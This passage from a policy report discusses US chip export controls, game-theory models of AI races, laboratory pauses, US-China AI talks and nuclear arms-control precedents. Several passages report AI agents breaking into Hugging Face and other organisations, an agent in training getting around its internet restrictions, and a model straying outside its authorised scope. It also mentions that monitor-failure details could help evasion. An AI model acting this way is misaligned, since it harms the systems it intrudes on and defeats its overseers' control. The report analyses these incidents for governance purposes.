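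Diplomacy has also delayed additions to the US trade blacklist. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* repeats a Reuters report that Washington put off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 others to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld noted that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had made export controls "a bargaining chip". Export controls can't easily serve as a firm barrier if they are also used as concessions in negotiations.

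### Renting chips in another country

Until recently, a Chinese laboratory that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 to try to end this. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule separately requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. It can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner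 starts renting them to a restricted customer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule also covers a data center that trains a model itself and then supplies it to a Chinese company (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

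The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used above for Alibaba, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at any one site, and BIS counts linked sites together. The limit is less useful against internal deployment, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A Chinese laboratory could use 700 rented chips to run many research agents.

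The rule has the same legal weakness as the June letter to Anthropic, because Commerce had long treated rented computing as a service, not an export. BIS also supported the House's January bill on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers from this support that BIS apparently believed it needed a new statute. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023. A data-center owner with a lot to lose may well challenge that reading in court.

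### The chip bills in the defense package

Congress may settle the question. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report of 4 December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The three will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but neither chamber had voted on the final package when the report appeared. The White House could still press for changes. Last year it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

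The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described the ban in a version circulating in November as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or inventory.

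Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies over controls on chipmaking machines, and if that failed, the administration would have to impose the controls on foreign companies. Capstone, a consultancy, expects in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* that the bill will force allies to adopt controls comparable to America's. That could cost them a lot, since ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, and 20% of its 2025 revenue would have been $5.5 billion. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. This change may affect China's output over the next few years more than the limits on new sales, because machines this complex need regular maintenance.

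### How far behind are Chinese laboratories?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI puts the gap on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. These figures are a reasonable but rough guide to how far China trails the United States, because most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies and most of the strongest closed ones from American companies. The real gap may be smaller, since a Chinese laboratory may be keeping its best model private. However, American laboratories use new models internally for weeks before announcing them, which widens the gap.

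It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from export controls. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), the chairmen of two House committees credit controls on chips and chipmaking tools with strengthening America's advantage. But American laboratories also have more money and started earlier. The chairmen also say China gets around the controls through smuggling, remote access and *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation helps a laboratory with few chips keep up.

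China's chip production is the best evidence that the controls have an effect. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved more than four times that many imported chips in about five months. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but without EUV machines Chinese factories must print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. BIS has also tried to limit Huawei's customers. In May 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

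A shortage of chips limits how many models a laboratory can train and how many copies it can run, but it doesn't directly affect whether those models are misaligned. A Chinese laboratory with half the chips can run half as many research agents, but if the model is misaligned, all of them will be. The shortage might even make things worse, because safety testing also uses chips and a laboratory that is behind has a reason to use them to catch up instead.

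### What a four-month lead buys

Suppose every American laboratory stops developing new models while Chinese laboratories carry on. If the American lead is L months, the pause lasts P months, and the Chinese laboratories advance at r times their previous pace, the lead at the end of the pause is L − rP. If the lead is four months and the Chinese laboratories keep their previous pace (r = 1), a two-month pause leaves a two-month lead, while a six-month pause leaves the Chinese laboratories two months ahead.

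The table gives the remaining lead, in months, for other cases. A minus sign means the rival is ahead. The two shortest pauses match the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, either alone (45 days) or followed by one final order (135 days).

| Length of pause | Four-month lead, rival keeps pace | Four-month lead, rival at half pace | Seven-month lead, rival keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
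| 1.5 months (45 days) | 2.5 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| 4.4 months (135 days) | −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 months | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 months | −8 | −2 | −5 |

The result depends heavily on the rival's pace, r. A laboratory that learns by distilling American models would slow down if no new ones appeared, so r would probably fall as the laboratory caught up. But r could rise if the rival's own models began to speed up its research. At twice the previous pace, a four-month lead would last only two months. Chip controls lower r, but they extend the lead only slightly unless they are very effective. Cutting the rival's pace by a fifth would extend a four-month lead to five months.

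An emergency order would also be unlikely to stop every American laboratory, because it names one developer and that developer's American competitors would keep working. The developer would fall behind them, but the country's lead would barely change. The fear of losing to China is therefore a better argument against a national pause than against halting one dangerous model.

A ban on internal use also does not stop all progress, because researchers can still work without the model. If the model had doubled their speed, losing it would halve their pace. Their lead would then shrink by half a month each month, so a four-month lead would last eight months.

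Finally, the calculation measures only time. A lead helps safety if laboratories use it to find and fix misalignment, and a country that keeps its lead by running a misaligned model gains little from it.

### Models that no one can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards through further training and use it secretly within their own organisation. A government order to the original developer would affect only its future models.

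One country can therefore gain only limited time by keeping a model private. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill. If open models are four to seven months behind on such tasks, defenders had from the announcement in early April until sometime between early August and early November to fix their software before anyone could download a similarly skilled model. That time was valuable, but restricting access for longer would not have extended it.

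American export law is little help here. The Biden administration wrote a control on the weights of advanced models, but the control never covered published weights, BIS never enforced it, and the November rule removed it. The US government could ban American companies from hosting a dangerous open model, which would reduce casual use but wouldn't affect copies elsewhere.

Open release does have a safety advantage, because researchers anywhere can examine the model for signs of misalignment. Outsiders can't do that with a model a Chinese laboratory keeps to itself, so an American government worried about China's internal models would learn more from the models Chinese companies publish.

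### Conditions, locks and shared methods

A government that controls a large market can set conditions for entering it. The EU AI Act applies to a developer anywhere that sells its model in the EU, so a Chinese laboratory with European customers has to follow the same rules as an American one. The EU could go further and make access depend on how a developer supervises its internal models. But a developer can lose at most its European business, so this threat would have no effect on a laboratory without European customers. A laboratory with €2 billion in worldwide turnover, including €100 million from Europe, might accept an inspection that costs €5 million a year, but it would leave Europe before it gave up an internal model that put it months ahead.

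Chip sales could also carry safety conditions. The reported terms of the H200 licenses covered American supply, customers' security and military use, but not how buyers test or supervise their models. Washington could, for example, have asked Alibaba to publish its procedures for internal deployment in return for 75,000 chips. Alibaba might have refused, and if it had agreed, American officials would have had trouble checking whether it complied. Still, the condition would have addressed safety directly, unlike a ban or a 25% fee.

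Protecting weights from theft is the least controversial measure. A thief who copies the leading model wipes out most of a four-month lead in a day. Theft remains a danger during a pause, since a model that its owner has stopped using is still worth stealing. Governments can help with security standards, staff vetting and intelligence about attacks. These measures work whether or not the rival cooperates, but they only keep a foreign laboratory from stealing an American model and don't affect the models it builds itself.

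Sharing safety methods is the one measure that could make a foreign laboratory's own models safer. OpenAI published a detailed account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Chinese engineers can use it to look for the same behavior in their own agents. Laboratories don't want their agents to seize control of their computers, so they have a reason to adopt good monitoring tools, even from a competitor. Sharing carries some risk because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army, and details of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. Governments can reasonably hold back those details and share tests, incident reports and monitoring methods.

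### Do controls buy time or harden the rivalry?

Supporters of strict controls argue that a lead gives American laboratories time to be careful. A company four months ahead of its rival can spend two of them testing, but it would feel unable to spare a week if the two were level. Chips are also physical goods from a few factories, so they are easier to restrict than software or ideas. Selling them freely has drawbacks too. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the more open sales policy before 2018 earned revenue for American firms but also let China develop some competitive capabilities.

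Opponents reply that restrictions give China a strong reason to build a supply chain outside US control. Huawei may win the sales that Nvidia loses and spend the profits on better chips. In 2025 Beijing was already discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If China succeeds in building its own supply chain, the foreign direct product rule will restrict it much less. Opponents also say that a country that believes it is under economic attack will be less willing to discuss its AI safety problems with the attacker.

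The supporters have the better argument in the short run. Chinese companies would hardly have sought 3.4 million foreign chips if domestic ones met their needs, though some requests may have been speculative. The opponents may well be right over a decade, because China is spending heavily on its own chips and has a large home market. The next few years matter most for preventing the use of misaligned models, which favours keeping the controls on the largest clusters.

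American laboratories could use the months the chip controls provide to work on safety, but no law requires it, and competition with each other gives them a reason not to. Washington could also offer China access to chips in exchange for safety commitments. It could have tried this in the H200 decision, but the reported terms required money instead.

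## Why do laboratories and states keep racing, and when would they agree to stop?

A laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and if they carry on, the world is hardly any safer. Countries face the same problem. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows how two rivals can keep racing even though each would prefer that both stop. It also gives a rough idea of what would lead them to stop, such as stronger evidence of danger or a better chance of catching a rival that cheats.

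### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

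Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that skill varies between 0 and 1, just as safety does, and that no team knows any team's skill, including its own. With two teams at maximum enmity, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity from its maximum reduces the chance of disaster to zero, because neither team then gains enough from winning to justify any extra risk.

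In this model, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% at maximum enmity, and from zero to 42% at half that level. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, because any more caution would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake. A team with a lead of 0.4 runs a 60% risk of disaster at maximum enmity but only a 20% risk at half. A larger lead therefore reduces the risk, as supporters of chip controls argue, but hostility removes much of that benefit.

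This result complicates the case for inspecting laboratories, because an inspection can reveal how close a rival is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to build. The model is very simple, with one winner, one possible disaster and no penalties for cheating.

### When restraint holds

In an invented example that allows for cheating, two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 10, so each expects 5. But if either races, there is also a probability q of a catastrophe, in which case both get −20 instead.

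A lone racer's expected result is 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q. The table gives each rival's expected result at several levels of danger.

| What happens | Formula | q = 0 | q = 5% | q = 1/6 | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 10 − 30q | 10 | 8.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Both race | 5 − 25q | 5 | 3.75 | 0.8 | −2.5 |
| It holds back alone | −20q | 0 | −1 | −3.3 | −6 |

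Mutual restraint is stable if neither rival gains by breaking it. The payoff from restraint, 5, must therefore be at least the payoff from breaking it, 10 − 30q, which requires q to be at least 1/6, or about 17%. Mutual racing is stable at any q, because a rival that stops alone gives up 5 − 5q and gets nothing in return. At q = 30%, both would be far better off if both stopped, but each still does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

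At q = 5%, restraint isn't stable by itself, because a side that races alone gets 8.5, compared with 5 if both hold back. Both would still prefer an agreement to a race, which gives each side 3.75, but each would be tempted to cheat. Suppose a cheater gets 0 if the other side catches it in time, and the chance of that is p. Cheating then yields 8.5(1 − p) on average, which is less than 5 once p exceeds about 41%.

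This standard is easier to meet than most people would expect, but it depends heavily on how soon a secret project produces benefits. If the project takes a year to do so, and inspectors make independent checks every month, each check needs only about a 4% chance of finding it. If the project takes two months, each check needs a 23% chance. Internal use of a finished model may be closer to the second case, because the benefits start immediately.

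So far both rivals have had the same estimate of q. Suppose instead that one puts the danger at 30% and the other at 2%. The second expects a payoff of 9.4 if it races while the first holds back, so without good checks it will race. The first then expects −6 from holding back and −2.5 from racing, so it races too. Because the less worried rival's decision to race leads the more worried one to race, the more worried one has a strong reason to share its evidence.

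Rivals can also disagree about who will win. If one side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, its expected payoff from racing is 8 − 28q, so it prefers mutual restraint only if q is above about 11%. The side with a 20% chance prefers restraint at any q. The leader therefore has the least reason to agree to stop, even though its consent matters most.

### What laboratories have done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's caution similarly depends on the size of its lead. The company has a reasonable argument that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, but every laboratory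 can make that argument, including the least careful one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the problem in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Evaluators don't have to slow a laboratory down, so a company can admit them without falling behind its rivals. None of the three promised to train models more slowly if the others did.

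Laboratories have nevertheless paused work without waiting for rivals. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

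The simple race model doesn't predict these pauses, probably because it assumes that a catastrophe harms everyone equally. A laboratory whose agents attack another company faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, but its competitors don't. Fear of those consequences can make a company stop on its own. But the pauses were short and followed failures the companies had already seen. AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December, so OpenAI's progress can't have stopped for long. Such fear also does little to stop a company from deploying a model whose misalignment nobody has noticed.

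Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. If companies already delay risky models voluntarily, a collective slowdown would mostly hold back the safe ones. This is a fair argument about releases, but it is less persuasive about internal deployment, which can continue while a launch is delayed.

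Even companies that wanted to slow down together might break the law by agreeing to do so. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to train smaller models or release them later could look like a pact to limit output. A safety motive might not make the pact legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competing on price by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be too dangerous to allow.

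Each company can pause alone, and companies can lobby together for a law that binds them all. They can probably share safety research and incident reports if they leave out prices and product plans. The government could also give them legal protection. The Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defense for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defense, though using it to slow down an industry would be new. Congress could write a clearer exemption. The White House Accord is no substitute, because it doesn't set a pace.

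### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump opposes any agreement to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States was against "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called AI "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

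Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, is more interested in cooperation but also wants to stay ahead. After the Shenzhen summit he told CNBC that American laboratories' lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which hackers were reportedly using in attacks (UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, from a Reuters report). In May he had said that the two countries could have good discussions because the United States was ahead, and he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China had such a lead. In the invented example, a large lead does make the trailing side more eager to talk, but it also makes the leader less willing to give anything up.

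China's official statements are much more supportive of international rules. After the September summit in Washington, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks together and keep it under human control, according to an account from the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

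The state-run newspaper China Daily links AI safety to chip restrictions. Its 12 November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), argues that Washington contradicts itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. It calls for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within limits. Four days later, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it.

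These statements are what you would expect from a country that is behind. International rules could hold back the leader, and lifting the chip controls would help China catch up. The concern about safety could still be sincere, since a Chinese laboratory's agents could escape as easily as an American one's. But none of the statements includes an offer to slow down a Chinese laboratory or let foreigners check what it does. Beijing could also end its exemption for internal models without an international agreement.

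### The dialogue and the incident channel

So far, the US and Chinese governments have only held talks. On 20 September, at trade talks in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's Commerce Ministry counts the meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

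Trump and Xi approved the plan at their summit later that week. In a fact sheet of 25 September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

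In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly about a serious incident, and that he expected them to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). If these methods include tests for misalignment, laboratories in both countries could also apply them to models they use only internally.

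Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not run major military operations by itself. No written statement from the talks includes this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, says the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no military limits. It also says Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding, which also has little to do with a laboratory's internal models.

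Both governments had confirmed that the next round of the AI dialogue would be held on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Neither appears to have announced a result by early December, and it is unclear whether the round took place. There is also no public sign that they have settled how the incident channel will work. As of mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

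The channel's usefulness will depend on which incidents trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have.

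Triolo also says that both governments would first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents to them. Neither country has a national rule that clearly covers incidents inside a laboratory, and this is the biggest practical obstacle. Even with such a rule, Washington could hardly have warned anyone in July before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

A working channel would still be valuable. If an American laboratory's agents attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a prompt call could prevent retaliation. The channel could also bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together, which matters a great deal in the invented example. But an incident report also shows how capable a rival's agents are. News that they had broken into a well-defended network might frighten a government into caution or convince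 it that it was falling behind.

### The case that no deal is possible

One obstacle to a deal is that American officials believe they are winning and that winning protects them. A mutual halt would mean giving up that advantage for protection against a danger the president considers small. China also has reason to refuse if a halt would leave it permanently behind. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. He says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both sides think they can gain by continuing.

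Cheating would also be tempting and hard to detect, since better algorithms and internal use of AI leave few traces. The two governments would have to trust each other on the activities that might decide the race, and they don't have that trust now. In the week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

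Finally, both sides may fear a catastrophe and still race. In the example, mutual racing remains stable even at a 30% risk of catastrophe. A president convinced of the danger might decide that his country had to build the technology first because he trusted its laboratories more than the other side's. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has taken much the same view of its competitors, though it worries about misalignment more openly than most governments do.

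### The case that shared danger makes one possible

Supporters of a deal can accept nearly all of this and still argue that AI differs from an ordinary arms race, in which the winner gets a weapon it controls. A country that wins by deploying a misaligned model may not control it, and the harm will spread beyond its borders. Neither Beijing nor Washington wants agents that ignore orders, so they share an interest in preventing this even if they dislike each other.

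Governments' estimates of the danger can also change quickly. Within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face breach, an American president who rejects global governance of AI had agreed to discuss AI's risks with his main rival and to set up a warning channel. The breach can't be the whole explanation, because Bessent was already promising AI talks in May, when the main worry was keeping powerful models away from hackers and terrorists. But he now says the talks could also cover uncontrollable agents. Another serious incident, especially one that crossed a border, could shift both governments' positions further.

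The two countries could also agree to something narrower than stopping the race, such as keeping models that fail certain alignment tests away from AI research and critical systems. Both could then continue most of their work, so a cheat would gain less. If racing alone were worth 7 in the example instead of 10, and nothing else changed, restraint would be stable once q reached about 7%, not 17%. At q = 5%, a 12% chance of catching a cheat in time would be enough, compared with 41%. The leader would also find it easier to sign because less would be at stake.

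The opponents have the stronger case against a general halt, since the US government rejects the idea and China hasn't offered one. But supporters are more convincing on narrow commitments, which ask each country to give up something it would be foolish to want anyway. Experts who spoke to VOA had similarly modest hopes for the November round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for the countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

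Gilad Abiri goes further in a 24 November opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. To address misaligned models inside laboratories, the governments would have to start with what developers must do before they use a system themselves. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss this on 14 and 15 December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

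## What do nuclear, chemical, biological and ozone controls show?

Governments that distrust each other have restricted dangerous technologies before. They have kept count of plutonium, destroyed nerve gas and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They have also signed a ban on biological weapons that one of its main sponsors secretly broke for almost two decades. Five features account for much of the difference:

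- whether the main ingredient is scarce and easy to see
- whether inspectors can tell civil uses from forbidden ones
- how fast a cheat can succeed
- how much a cheat gains
- what a country loses by staying out

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under certain conditions. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control in the two years to June 1946. One of them, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came from a group of American officials and scientists who doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. According to a history from Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, the group wanted an international authority to own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs.

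Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties for violators. He demanded that punishment be "immediate and certain", with no veto in the Security Council, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union wanted the weapons abolished before an international authority was set up, and it refused to give up its veto.

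Whether controls or abolition came first, one side would be exposed. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have to abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If abolition came first, the Americans would destroy their bombs before anyone was in place to check on the Soviets.

The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows, from cables in Stalin's files, that he had approved a call for permanent international inspection in November 1946. The offer may have been purely tactical, because in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given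 it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not regard such proposals as fair. China could make the same objection to a halt in AI development while American laboratories are four months ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the episode because the shock of the bomb led powerful people to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive, though this openness was brief.

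### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

As an invented example, suppose a country has 70 ambiguous tremors a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. They would have a 42% chance of reaching at least one test site with seven visits and a 20% chance with three. Even with seven, they would miss the cheating more often than not unless they had some other clue.

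In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two countries also disagreed about inspection procedures. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

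A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the negotiations, Daley describes how opponents of a full test ban assumed that this method would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about secret data centers. They would sometimes be right, so the parties would need to test the claim.

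Scientists from many countries later spent two decades developing and testing detection methods for a full ban on nuclear tests. Governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It is still not in force, but its monitoring system is operating. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, the system has 337 facilities and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Technical work can therefore start well before a political agreement, though an AI agreement could hardly wait twenty years for the technical work.

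### Keeping count of nuclear material

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return they keep the right to civil nuclear power. The five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

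The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries keep this promise. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors measure the material, seal containers and leave cameras running. Much of the work resembles an audit. For any period, the inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

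For example, suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and has 504 kg at the end. It can't account for 6 kg. Inspectors compare the gap with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary puts this at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The 6 kg gap is smaller, but a 1% error in measuring the plant's receipts would be 8 kg. At a plant this large, inspectors can't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb from the accounts alone, so they also rely on the seals and cameras.

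Inspectors also have to find a diversion in time. The glossary estimates how long a country would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else:

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | 1–3 weeks |
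| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time available for detection should roughly match these figures. In practice, the IAEA has usually aimed to check the most dangerous materials about once a month. A country that diverted plutonium metal just after a visit could therefore have the parts ready about three weeks before the next one. It might also fool the inspectors by falsifying records, installing dummy fuel or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

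Plutonium and enriched uranium suit IAEA inspection because they are scarce, hard to make and easy to measure. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities, but most of this experience comes from countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that inspection in the five recognised nuclear powers rests on voluntary offers, and the IAEA's conclusions there cover only selected facilities. Two of the five, the United States and China, are the countries whose consent matters most for AI, and neither has ever opened its whole nuclear industry to these inspectors.

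### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

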